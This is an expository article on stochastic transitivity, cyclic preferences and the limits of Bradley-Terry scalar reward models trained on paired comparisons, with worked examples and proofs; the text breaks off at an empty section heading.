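# Strong stochastic transitivity and cyclic preferences: what a reward model can learn from comparisons

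## Preference matrices and the degrees of transitivity

The method of paired comparisons measures preference by presenting two items at a time and recording which one a person picks. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s to scale sensations and attitudes, and economists use it to study demand. Chess federations rate players from the results of games, and developers of language models pay annotators to mark the better of two answers. People's choices are seldom perfectly consistent, because a person may pick differently when shown the same pair again, and two people may disagree. Researchers therefore assign each pair a probability that one item is chosen over the other, and study how the probabilities of different pairs are related. Stochastic transitivity refers to several conditions on these probabilities, all adapted from the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also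 prefer A to C.

The transitivity conditions matter for reward models, which learn from annotators' comparisons to give each answer a single number. These numbers always rank the answers, so if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can put the winner above the loser in every pair. In many other cases, a ranking exists but the probabilities still violate the strictest of the conditions, and the two failures are easy to confuse.

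### Three conditions and a cycle

The entry p_ij of a preference matrix is the probability that item i wins a comparison with item j. One of the two must win, so p_ij + p_ji = 1, and by convention p_ii = 1/2. Item i beats item j when p_ij is above 1/2. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, distinguish two interpretations of p_ij. In the econometrics of demand, it is the share of a population that prefers i to j. In psychology and experimental economics, it describes how one individual's choices vary from occasion to occasion. A pooled matrix, which averages over many people or annotators, can hide this difference. An entry of 0.7 could mean that seven out of ten people always pick i, or that all ten pick i 70% of the time.

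The three standard transitivity conditions apply to any three items i, j and k for which p_ij and p_jk are both at least one half. They differ in what they require of p_ik.

- Weak stochastic transitivity (WST): p_ik is at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST): p_ik is at least the smaller of p_ij and p_jk.
- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST): p_ik is at least the larger of p_ij and p_jk.

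A matrix satisfies a condition only if every triple does, in whatever order one takes its members. SST implies MST, and MST implies WST.

A majority cycle consists of three or more items, each of which beats the next, while the last beats the first. A matrix that contains one is cyclic. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, give rock-paper-scissors as an everyday example and point out that a cycle rules out a ranking, because whichever member is placed first, another member beats it. WST excludes cycles of any length. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Under WST, the first two results imply that p_AC is at least one half. Since C beats D, WST then implies that p_AD is also at least one half, so D cannot beat A.

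For example, annotators comparing three answers to one prompt might pick A over B with probability 0.8 and B over C with probability 0.7. Which conditions the matrix satisfies then depends on p_AC, the probability that they pick A over C. If p_AC is at least 0.8, the matrix satisfies SST. If it is at least 0.7 but below 0.8, the matrix satisfies MST but not SST. If it is above 0.5 but below 0.7, the matrix satisfies only WST. If it is below 0.5, C beats A and the matrix is cyclic. At exactly 0.5, C ties with A, so there is no majority cycle, but WST still fails. Given that tie and A's win over B, WST requires C to beat B at least half the time, but C does so only 30% of the time.

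So a matrix with p_AC at 0.75, or even 0.6, violates SST but is not cyclic, since all three majorities agree on the ranking A, B, C.

There are good reasons to expect matrices in this middle ground. He and Natenzon retell an example that goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage and, in another form, to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child takes the better bicycle over the plain one every time and still hesitates between it and the pony. Under SST the bell would have to settle that choice too, with probability 1, because the better bicycle always wins against the plain one and the plain one is level with the pony. MST requires only that the better bicycle do no worse than even against the pony. Nothing in the child's behaviour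 is circular; some pairs are just harder to compare than others. (Experiments have found SST broken in some settings and intact in others.)

In He and Natenzon's view, WST has the opposite fault, because it allows p_AC to be 0.51 even when p_AB and p_BC are both 0.95. They compared the conditions by counting how many orderings of the probabilities each one allows. If p_AB, p_BC and p_AC all exceed one half and all differ, there are six ways to order them by size. WST allows all six, MST allows the four in which p_AC is not the smallest, and SST allows the two in which p_AC is the largest. MST allows less than a quarter of the orderings that WST allows with four items, and less than one in seventeen with five. This share approaches zero as the number of items grows.

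There are two common ways to define a best item, even without a full ranking. A Condorcet winner beats every other item more than half the time. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner as long as p_AC exceeds one half, and there is none in the cyclic range. An item's Borda score is its average probability of winning against the other items, which gives (0.8 + p_AC)/2 for A, 0.45 for B and (1.3 − p_AC)/2 for C. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) note in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* that the Borda scores of an SST matrix agree with the underlying ranking. But Borda scores exist for every matrix, including cyclic ones, so being able to produce a ranking is no evidence that the preferences are transitive. With p_AC at 0.45, the scores are 0.625, 0.45 and 0.425, which rank A first and C last even though C beats A 55% of the time.

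### Models that give each item one score

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each item i a score s_i and sets the log-odds that i beats j equal to s_i − s_j. Because score differences add, odds multiply along a chain. In the example, the odds of A over B are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and those of B over C are 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, so the odds of A over C must be 28/3. This makes p_AC exactly 28/31, or about 0.903, whereas SST permits any value from 0.8 to 1. The cycle sum is the sum of the log-odds around a closed loop, such as A over B, B over C, C over A. It is zero on every loop exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. Despite the name, a nonzero cycle sum does not imply a majority cycle. At p_AC = 0.8 the sum is about 0.85, but the matrix is SST and has no majority cycle.

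In L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, each item evokes an impression whose strength fluctuates around the item's score according to a normal distribution, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, Case V, all impressions fluctuate equally and independently, so p_ij is the normal distribution function of the suitably scaled score difference. For the running example, this gives p_AC of about 0.914, which would take thousands of comparisons between A and C to distinguish from Bradley-Terry's 0.903. Morrison (1963), in *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, obtained 42 models by relaxing Case V's assumptions and found stochastic transitivity vulnerable in most of them.

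The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both have the form p_ij = F(s_i − s_j), where the link function F is increasing and turns a score difference into a probability. F is the logistic function in Bradley-Terry and the normal cumulative distribution function in Thurstone. Every matrix of this form is SST. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the whole family together.

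Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for tuning chat models, uses the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next word, to give high probability to the annotators' choices. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the reward of an answer to the given prompt, σ is the logistic function, and σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers with high reward. This kind of reward model is called scalar because it assigns each answer one number and predicts comparisons from those numbers alone. For any fixed prompt, its predictions therefore form a Bradley-Terry matrix, even if the annotators'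 own matrix is not one. A general preference model scores the two answers jointly, so it can represent majority cycles.

### Strong transitivity as an ordering of rows

Statisticians often define SST through an ordering of the items rather than through triples. Shah and colleagues call a matrix SST if the items can be ordered so that, whenever i comes before j, p_ik ≥ p_jk for every k. That is, the better item does at least as well as the worse one against every opponent. The running example with p_AC = 0.75 has no cycle but fails this condition. B beats C, but B wins only 20% of its comparisons with A, while C wins 25%. This rules out the ordering A, B, C, and no other ordering of the three items meets the condition.

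When no pair of distinct items stands at exactly one half, this definition and the triple condition pick out the same matrices.

If the triple condition holds and i beats j, then p_ik ≥ p_jk for any third item k. When j beats k, this follows directly from the triple condition. When k beats j but i beats k, p_jk is below one half and p_ik is above it. When k beats both, the triple condition applied to k, i and j gives p_kj ≥ p_ki, and subtracting both sides from 1 gives p_jk ≤ p_ik. The inequality also holds in columns i and j, since p_ii = 1/2 > p_ji and p_ij > 1/2 = p_jj. The winner's row therefore dominates the loser's row. Because there are no ties and the triple condition excludes cycles, the majorities form a complete ranking, which gives the required ordering.

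Conversely, suppose an ordering with dominating rows exists. If i comes before j, dominance in column j gives p_ij ≥ p_jj = 1/2, and since ties are excluded, i beats j. So i comes before j exactly when i beats j. Now suppose i beats j and j beats k, so i comes before j and j before k. Row i dominates row j in column k, so p_ik ≥ p_jk. Row j dominates row k in column i, so p_ji ≥ p_ki, which is equivalent to p_ik ≥ p_ij. These two lower bounds on p_ik give the triple condition.

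The ordering definition and the triple condition can disagree when there are ties. Let p_12 = p_23 = 0.5 and p_13 = 0.9. The rows are (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), and each dominates the next, so the ordering definition holds. But item 3 ties with item 2, and item 2 with item 1, so the triple condition requires p_31 to be at least 0.5. Since p_31 is 0.1, even WST fails. This pattern could plausibly arise when people compare three weights by hand and can tell the lightest from the heaviest, but can't tell either from the middle one.

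Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, shows that the triple condition is equivalent, with or without ties, to the rule that row i dominates row j whenever p_ij is at least one half. Under that rule, two tied items must have identical rows, because each row dominates the other. The ordering definition leaves the order of tied items open and lets their rows differ. The two definitions can therefore disagree even when WST holds. Ryan's example has p_12 = 3/4, p_13 = 2/3 and p_23 = 1/2. Ordering the items 1, 3, 2 gives dominating rows, but p_13 is less than the 3/4 that the triple condition requires. The difference matters little for measured preferences, since true probabilities are rarely exactly one half. It can matter for theorems, because a result proved under one definition does not carry over to tied matrices under the other.

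### The matrix and the labels drawn from it

We observe annotators' labels, each recording which item in a pair won, but not the preference matrix itself. In the simplest set-up that Shah and colleagues analyse, each pair of items i and j gets a single comparison, which i wins with probability p_ij. Because the outcomes are random, a cycle among the labels does not necessarily mean that the matrix contains one.

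Suppose A, B and C are ranked in that order, best first, and the better item wins every pair with probability 0.7. Pananjady and colleagues call such a matrix, in which all pairs share one probability, a noisy sorting model, and it satisfies SST. If we draw one label per pair, the labels form the loop "A over B, B over C, C over A" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and the reverse loop with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, so 21% of such triples are circular. If annotators had no preferences and tossed coins, each loop would have probability 1/8, and 25% of triples would be circular, just four percentage points more than with a perfectly ordered preference.

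The same arithmetic for the running example, with p_AB = 0.8 and p_BC = 0.7, gives the following.

| p_AC | Strongest condition that holds | Chance that one label per pair forms a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.903 | SST (and Bradley-Terry) | 10.8% |
| 0.80 | SST | 16% |
| 0.75 | MST | 18.5% |
| 0.60 | WST | 26% |
| 0.40 | none: majority cycle | 36% |

At p_AC = 0.6 the matrix has a clear ranking but yields circular labels more often than coin tosses do. A general bound explains the table. Let a, b and c stand for p_AB, p_BC and p_AC, with a and b at least one half. The chance of a circular triple is ab(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − b)c, which never increases as c rises. When c equals m, the smaller of a and b, this chance is m(1 − m), which is at most a quarter. So no MST triple produces circular labels more than 25% of the time, and a similar calculation shows that every cyclic triple does so more than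 25% of the time. A triple that satisfies only WST can have a rate above or below 25%.

This test works only for a triple chosen beforehand. Morrison concluded that too many circular triads cannot refute any of the transitivity conditions unless the experimenter can predict which items will violate them. When every pair in a large set has one label, the triples cannot all be circular. Among 100 items, at most 41,650 of the 161,700 triples can be, or just under 26%. Labeling each pair by coin toss produces nearly the same rate on average.

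Repeated labels distinguish a transitive triple from a cyclic one. If three annotators label each pair of the transitive 0.7 triple and the majority decides, the rate of circular outcomes drops from 21% with one label to 17%, and with eleven annotators it drops to 7%. In a cyclic triple, where each item beats the next with probability 0.7 all the way round, the rate rises from 37% with one label to 49% with three and 78% with eleven. These figures assume labels are independent and all annotators share the same probabilities.

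Standard software also works from the labels. R Documentation's *Stochastic Transitivity* describes a function that takes a table of choice counts and returns the number of violations of weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity (WST, MST and SST), and a likelihood-ratio test for WST. The counts alone don't show whether a violation comes from the preference matrix or from chance. In the function's built-in example, a table of choices among celebrities, WST and MST hold but SST does not.

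### Where the conditions came from

The terms date from the 1950s, when economists were trying to reconcile utility theory with the fact that people do not always repeat their choices. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, a technical report published as a book chapter the following year, list the existing ways to handle this inconsistency. One could treat every deviation as a mistake, claim that the options had changed between choices, or interpret inconsistency as indifference, which they thought would make indifference nearly universal. They preferred to include choice probabilities in the axioms. Their theory implied transitivity conditions on triples of items, and they tested those because a single failing triple would refute it. The three-case argument above, from triples to rows, is essentially theirs. They credit the terms "weak" and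 "strong" stochastic transitivity to Vail, who wrote an unpublished manuscript for a University of Michigan seminar. Morrison's bibliography dates the manuscript to April 1953.

The moderate condition came slightly later. Marschak attributed it to work by John Chipman and Georgescu-Roegen from 1958 to 1960, according to He and Natenzon. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, published in a collected volume in 1960, instead modeled choice probabilities through a person who draws one complete ranking at random from a set of rankings. Fishburn (1973), in *Binary choice probabilities*, then showed how the varieties of stochastic transitivity relate to one another. The ordering definition of SST corresponds to that paper's weak independence condition, which requires that no two rows of the matrix cross.

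Some authors, including He and Natenzon, reserve "strong" for a stricter condition, which Fishburn calls strict stochastic transitivity: p_ik must exceed the larger of p_ij and p_jk whenever both are above one half. Under this condition, the running example fails when p_AC is exactly 0.8, and so does the triple with every pair at 0.7. He and Natenzon tighten MST in a similar way, which rules out p_AC = 0.7, but they add that their version and the usual one cannot be distinguished with any finite amount of data.

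## Theorems on what a single score can reproduce

Whether a scalar reward model can represent a preference matrix depends on how much of the matrix it has to reproduce. The weakest requirement is that the item that wins more often in each pair has the higher score. This is possible whenever the matrix contains no majority cycle. If the two scores also have to determine the winning probability, through some function that rises with the first item's score and falls with the second's, the matrix must satisfy SST. Reward models in use follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they can reproduce a matrix exactly only if its cycle sum is zero on every loop.

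### Which item wins each pair

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, state the weakest requirement for reward models. They say a reward captures a preference matrix if r_i > r_j whenever p_ij is above one half. The gap can be any size, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority can have the same difference in reward. They prove that if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no majority cycle.

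If majority preferences contain a cycle, no single score can rank every item above the items it beats, because the score would have to fall at every step around the cycle. Conversely, a finite set without a majority cycle always contains an item that no other item beats. Otherwise one could start anywhere and keep moving to an item that beats the current one until some item came up twice, which would complete a cycle. One can therefore give the unbeaten item the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining items, assigning a lower score each time. Every item then scores higher than all the items it beats.

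The sorting argument also works with ties, because a tied pair puts no restriction on the scores. If tied items must also have equal scores, the condition becomes WST. In the running example with p_AC = 0.5, scores of 3, 2 and 1 put A above B and B above C, as the majorities require, but no scores can do that and also be equal for A and C.

When there are no ties, checking the items three at a time is enough to tell whether there is a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues prove this by considering a shortest majority cycle. Suppose it has more than three members and runs from A to B and onward to Z, with Z beating A. If Z beat B, dropping A would leave a shorter cycle. So B beats Z, and A, B and Z form a cycle of three, which is also shorter. With ties, checking three at a time can miss a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats A, and the other two pairs are tied, there is a majority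 cycle of four but none of three.

A cycle may affect only part of a ranking. Liu and colleagues also show that, without ties, any set of items splits in exactly one way into an ordered series of blocks. Each block is either a single item or a group whose members all lie on one majority cycle, and every item in an earlier block beats every item in a later one. In one of their examples, y_1 beats y_2 with probability 0.51, y_2 beats y_3 with probability 0.51 and y_3 beats y_1 with probability 0.54, while y_4 beats all three with probabilities between 0.51 and 0.53. The first block is y_4 alone, and the second contains the other three. A scalar reward must get at least one of the six pairs wrong, but it can still correctly rank y_4, the Condorcet winner, first.

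This theorem is about whether a set of numbers can match a given matrix, wherever it came from, whereas Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules for combining individual rankings into a collective one.

### Probabilities from two scores

Scores can predict the majority winner of every pair without predicting how often it wins. A stronger requirement is that p_ij equal F(s_i, s_j), where F never falls as the first score rises and never rises as the second does. The same gap between scores can give one probability when both are high and another when both are low. Ryan proves that for a finite set of items, such an F exists, with scores that rank the items as the majorities do, exactly when the matrix satisfies the triple condition for SST.

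Under SST, the majorities form a ranking, possibly with ties. We can choose any scores that follow this ranking, with equal scores for tied items, and define F(s_i, s_j) to be p_ij. F is well defined because tied items have identical rows under the triple condition. It is also monotone in the required directions because a winner's row dominates the loser's. Conversely, suppose that F and the scores exist and that i wins at least half its comparisons with j. Then s_i is at least s_j, so F(s_i, s_k) is at least F(s_j, s_k) for every k. Row i therefore dominates row j, which is equivalent to SST.

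In this construction the scores carry no information beyond the ranking. They could be the numbers 1 to n, with F as a lookup table containing the preference matrix. Ryan notes that any increasing transformation of the scores works equally well if F is changed to match. So SST guarantees a scale, but the gaps between scores have no meaning of their own. In a Bradley-Terry model the gaps are meaningful, because the preference matrix determines every score difference.

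In 1969, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo studied a stronger version, called simple scalability, in which F must rise strictly in the first score and fall strictly in the second. As Ryan recounts, they proved it equivalent to strict stochastic transitivity, which the running example satisfies at p_AC = 0.85 but not at 0.8. At 0.8, A beats B and C equally often even though B scores higher than C, which is impossible if F falls strictly in the second score.

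Under the strict version, i beats j exactly when i does better than j against any given opponent, so the probability of winning against one fixed item can serve as the score. Ryan's proof builds the scale this way. The method can fail under ordinary SST. For example, if the better item wins every pair with probability 0.7, the second- and third-ranked items both score 0.3 against the top item, even though the second beats the third 70% of the time.

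We can also relax the requirement by letting tied items have different scores. A theorem of Fishburn's, which Ryan reproduces, shows that the condition is then the ordering definition of SST. In the example of the three weights, scores of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce the matrix if F(3, 2) and F(2, 1) are one half and F(3, 1) is 0.9.

These results also hold for countably infinite sets. They can fail on uncountable sets, where Fishburn constructed a matrix that satisfies SST but has no such F. This exception does not affect language models, because their possible answers are finite strings from a finite vocabulary and so form a countable set.

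### Probabilities from a score difference

In a stricter model, the probability depends only on the difference s_i − s_j, through a link function F. With three items and a free choice of F, this adds no restriction beyond SST. For instance, if p_AC = 0.85, the gap between A and B can be 2 and the gap between B and C can be 1, with F(1) = 0.7, F(2) = 0.8 and F(3) = 0.85. If p_AC = 0.8, the same scores work with F flat between 2 and 3.

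With four items, the difference form also implies that if p_12 > p_34, then p_13 ≥ p_24. Because the link is nondecreasing, p_12 > p_34 implies s_1 − s_2 > s_3 − s_4. Adding s_2 − s_3 to both sides gives s_1 − s_3 > s_2 − s_4, and applying the link gives p_13 ≥ p_24. The argument assumes nothing else about the link.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which a buyer compares four cars and breaks this rule. The cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter, and they have the same order in comfort, with car 1 the most comfortable. Whenever one car is more efficient by at least 10 kilometers per liter, the buyer always takes it. Otherwise the choice depends on comfort, through an ordinary score-difference model. Fuel economy therefore settles the comparisons of car 4 with cars 1 and 2, and comfort settles the rest. The probabilities that matter are these:

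| Comparison | Probability that the first car wins | Deciding attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 against car 2 | 6/8 | comfort |
| Car 3 against car 4 | 5/8 | comfort |
| Car 1 against car 3 | 7/8 | comfort |
| Car 2 against car 4 | 8/8 | fuel economy |

Since 6/8 is greater than 5/8, a score-difference model would need p_13 to be at least p_24, but 7/8 is less than 1. The matrix is still SST, because car 1 also beats car 4 with certainty and any value of p_23 from 1/2 to 7/8 leaves every row dominating the next. If comfort follows a Bradley-Terry model, p_23 is 0.7, which is within this range. The buyer is consistent, and both attributes rank the cars in the same order, but a single scale cannot express that a large gap in fuel economy counts for more than the comfort scores would suggest.

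In Proposition 1, Shah and colleagues extend the example to any set of four or more items. They construct an SST matrix whose mean squared distance per entry from every score-difference model exceeds a fixed positive constant, whatever the scores and the link. They divide the items into four equal groups and give pairs from different groups the probabilities of the corresponding cars. Any four items taken one from each group repeat the conflict, so the misfit does not shrink as the number of items grows.

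The constant is small, however. Moving 6/8 and 5/8 to their midpoint, a shift of 1/16 each, removes the conflict in one group of four. Over the whole matrix, the root-mean-square error is then 1/32, or about three percentage points. More data would not close this gap, but a reward model with an error of that size could still be useful. The proposition shows that SST is a much wider class than the score-difference models, but not how far real preferences lie outside those models.

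### Dividing the score gap by a distance

Many matrices violate SST because some pairs, like the bicycle and the pony, are harder to compare than others. Halff's moderate utility model (1976) allows for this by dividing the score gap by a distance between the two items, so that p_ij = F((u_i − u_j)/d_ij). Here u is the score, F is a strictly increasing link, and d is a metric, meaning that the distance between two different items is positive, the same in both directions, and never more than the sum of their distances to a third item. For a given score gap, a larger distance brings the probability closer to one half. If all distances are equal, the model reduces to a score-difference model.

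He and Natenzon prove that a matrix on a finite set has this form exactly when it satisfies their version of MST, in which p_ik must exceed the smaller of p_ij and p_jk unless all three are equal. One half of the equivalence follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Since d_AC is at most d_AB + d_BC, the ratio for A over C satisfies

(u_A − u_C)/d_AC ≥ [(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C)]/(d_AB + d_BC).

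The right-hand side is an average of the ratios for A over B and for B over C, weighted by the distances. An average of two different numbers is greater than the smaller one, so p_AC is greater than the smaller of p_AB and p_BC.

The converse requires finding scores and distances for a given matrix. When there are no ties, one can space the scores of the n items one unit apart in the order of the majority ranking and set d_ij to the score gap times 1 + εf(p), where p is the winner's probability, f is a decreasing positive function and ε is a small positive number. The winner's ratio is then 1/(1 + εf(p)), which rises with p, so some increasing link maps it to p.

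It remains to check that d is a metric. Let a be the gap between A and B, and b the gap between B and C. The detour through B is no shorter than the direct distance if (a + b)f(p_AC) ≤ a·f(p_AB) + b·f(p_BC). When the three probabilities are equal, the two sides are equal. Otherwise p_AC is greater than at least one of the other two, and the inequality holds if f falls steeply enough, say by a factor of n from each probability in the matrix to the next higher one. If ε is small enough, detours through A or C are also no shorter than the direct distances.

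In the running example with p_AC = 0.75, a logistic link reproduces all three probabilities with scores of 3.08 for A, 1.69 for B and 0 for C, and distances of 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 2.80 between A and C. With p_AC = 0.6, no distances would work, because the average of the A–B and B–C ratios of score difference to distance can't give a probability below 0.7.

Several standard models are special cases. Thurstone's general model allows the impressions of two items to be correlated, and the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Two bicycles make nearly the same impression at any moment, so the distance between them is short and a bell can decide the choice. The pony is far from both, so the bell has little effect on a choice between the pony and either bicycle. The nested logit model, which economists use to model demand, sorts options into groups.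 Each group has its own distance between members, and options in different groups are separated by a common, usually longer distance. These models can violate SST, but they always satisfy MST.

A moderate utility model still ranks the items by one number each, but it also needs a distance for every pair, so it is not a scalar reward model. It also cannot represent a majority cycle, because the higher-scored item in a pair always wins more than half the time. A reward model with such a distance could therefore represent two answers as hard to compare while keeping a single ranking.

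### The logistic link and the cycle sum

Let ℓ_ij be the log-odds that i beats j. The Bradley-Terry model sets ℓ_ij = s_i − s_j, so the log-odds around the loop A, B, C add up to (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. The same cancellation occurs on longer loops.

Conversely, suppose the cycle sum is zero on every loop of three. Pick any item R as a reference and set s_i = ℓ_iR. The loop through i, j and R gives ℓ_ij + ℓ_jR + ℓ_Ri = 0. Since ℓ_Ri = −ℓ_iR, we get ℓ_ij = s_i − s_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. All probabilities must lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a certain win has infinite log-odds. The buyer who always prefers car 2 to car 4 is outside the model for this reason too.

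The proof uses only loops through the reference item, of which there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. For 100 answers, the matrix has 4,950 separate probabilities. With scores, we can choose 99 of them freely, and exact equations then determine the other 4,851. SST requires only inequalities, which a range of values can satisfy. If we draw the three probabilities for three items independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, four outcomes each have probability one quarter: the matrix is SST, MST but not SST, WST but not MST, or cyclic. The probability that Bradley-Terry holds exactly is zero.

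*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies the cycle sum to reward models. In its example, each of three answers beats the next in a cycle with probability 2/3, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The paper uses the same example to separate two sources of error. A reward model computes its score from internal features of an answer, so it must give the same score to answers that these features do not distinguish. If the features fail to separate y_1 from y_3, the model predicts 1/2 for that pair, although annotators choose y_1 only a third of the time. Better features can remove this constraint, but the error from the cycle would remain because no assignment of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences.

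Dong and colleagues conclude that no scalar reward can rationalize preferences with a nonzero cycle sum. This is correct if rationalizing means reproducing the probabilities exactly through the logistic link. Preferences can have a nonzero cycle sum without being circular, though. The running example with p_AC = 0.8 has a cycle sum of log(7/3) and is still SST.

The choice of link alone can also make the sum nonzero. Thurstone's Case V gives p_AC = 0.914, which makes the cycle sum −0.13, even though one score per item reproduces the matrix exactly through the normal link.

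The size of the cycle sum also doesn't show whether there is a majority cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.999, the sum is about 6.9 and the matrix is SST. If three items form a majority cycle, each beating the next with probability 0.51, the sum is only 0.12. Log-odds grow without limit as probabilities approach 1, so a modest difference between two lopsided comparisons can produce a large cycle sum.

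### Splitting the log-odds into scores and a remainder

Separating out the part of the log-odds that scores can explain makes the cycle sum easier to interpret. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) study comparisons with numerical outcomes, such as the margin of victory in a game. They use a decomposition due to Donald Saari to write the table of expected outcomes as the sum of a linear part, made up of score differences, and a cyclic part. The same algebra applies to log-odds because both tables change sign when the two items swap places.

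When the log-odds of every pair are available, an item's score is the average of its log-odds against all n items, counting its comparison with itself as zero. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic remainder. Each row of the remainder sums to zero, so no item has an advantage on average. The score differences and the remainder are orthogonal, so the sum of the squared log-odds over all pairs equals the sum of the squared score differences plus the sum of the squared remainders.

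For the running example with p_AC = 0.8, the scores are 0.92 for A, −0.18 for B and −0.74 for C. On their own, these give probabilities of 0.75 for A over B, 0.64 for B over C and 0.84 for A over C. The remainder adds 0.28 to the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A, which restores the original values. With three items, the remainder is always one third of the cycle sum on each pair. (Reward models minimize a different loss, so their fitted scores would differ somewhat from these.)

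In a three-item cycle where each item beats the next with probability 2/3, each item's log-odds average to zero. All three scores are therefore equal, and subtracting their differences leaves the whole log-odds matrix as the remainder.

For three items, the cyclic share of the squared log-odds distinguishes some of these cases better than the cycle sum does. Let x, y and z be the log-odds of A over B, B over C and A over C. The share is (x + y − z)²/[3(x² + y² + z²)]. Under MST, x, y and z are at least zero and z is no smaller than the smaller of x and y. The numerator is then at most the largest of the three squares, so the share is at most one third. In a majority cycle, x, y and −z are all positive, so the share is more than one third. A triple that satisfies only WST can have a share above or below one third.

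| p_AC | Cycle sum | Cyclic share of squared log-odds | What one score per item can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.914 | −0.13 | 0.1% | probabilities, with the normal link |
| 0.903 | 0 | 0% | probabilities, with the logistic link |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.5% | probabilities, with another strictly increasing link |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 5% | probabilities, with a link that is flat in places |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 11% | winners only; probabilities need distances |
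| 0.60 | 1.83 | 40% | winners only, even with distances |
| 0.40 | 2.64 | 83% | not even the winners |

As p_AC falls from 0.903, the remainder grows steadily, even as p_AC passes one half and the majority changes direction. The "cyclic part" is whatever score differences leave over under a particular link, so the name is misleading if it suggests that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A majority cycle arises only when the remainder is large enough to reverse the direction that the scores imply for at least one pair.

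When some pairs have no comparisons, HodgeRank, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, separates three components, which Singh and Davidov describe as a gradient flow, a curl flow and a harmonic flow. The gradient flow consists of the score differences, the curl flow captures inconsistency around triangles of compared items, and the harmonic flow captures inconsistency around longer loops that triangles do not fill. For instance, if four items have comparisons only around a square, there are no triangles and any inconsistency is harmonic. When all pairs are compared, every longer loop breaks down into triangles and the harmonic flow disappears.

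If the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that they connect all the items without closing a loop, no inconsistency can appear, because one can give any item a score of zero and work out every other score along the branches. Singh and Davidov prove that their test statistics are then always zero, so they cannot detect a departure from score differences, however large it is among the pairs that were not compared.

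Preference data for reward models often include only two answers per prompt. A single pair forms no loop, so some score difference fits its preference probability exactly, as long as neither answer always wins. The model may still fit the data badly overall because it shares weights across prompts. Computing a cycle sum for a prompt requires at least three answers to it and comparisons that close a loop.

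## Theorems on fitting a reward to a matrix it cannot represent

Training a reward model produces a score for every answer, even if no scores can reproduce the annotators' preference matrix. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by Borda score. This ranking matches the majority ranking whenever the matrix satisfies SST. Without SST, the fit can rank a Condorcet winner below another answer. Uneven sampling can cause such errors even under SST.

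### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda scores

Suppose that each answer has its own freely adjustable reward. Suppose also that annotators compare all pairs equally often, and so many times that the observed win rates equal the probabilities p_ij. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

L = −Σ [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)],

with one term for each pair. If all probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, this loss has a single minimum, apart from adding the same constant to every reward. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the condition for item k is

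Σ_j [p_kj(1 − σ(r_k − r_j)) − p_jk σ(r_k − r_j)] = 0,

where j runs over the other items. Since p_kj + p_jk = 1, each bracket simplifies to p_kj − σ(r_k − r_j), which gives

Σ_j σ(r_k − r_j) = Σ_j p_kj.

If item k met every other item once, the right-hand side would be its expected number of wins, and the left-hand side would be the number the fitted model predicts. The fitted model therefore matches every item's total, even when its probabilities for individual pairs are wrong. In the running example with p_AC = 0.8, it predicts 0.75 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C and 0.85 for A over C, where the true values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. Both sets of probabilities give totals of 1.6 for A and 0.9 for B.

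The totals determine the order of the rewards. If each item's comparison with itself counts as half a win in both the observed and predicted totals, the predicted total for item k is f(r_k), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all items j. Since f is increasing and is the same for every item, the item with the larger total has the larger reward. Without the extra half, the totals are proportional to the Borda scores, so the rewards and the Borda scores give the same ranking.

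Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell established this result for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Xiao, Shi and colleagues give a short proof using the row sums in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out that if developers train the chat model only to maximize reward, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, it will always give the answer with the highest Borda score.

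### When the fitted order is the majority order

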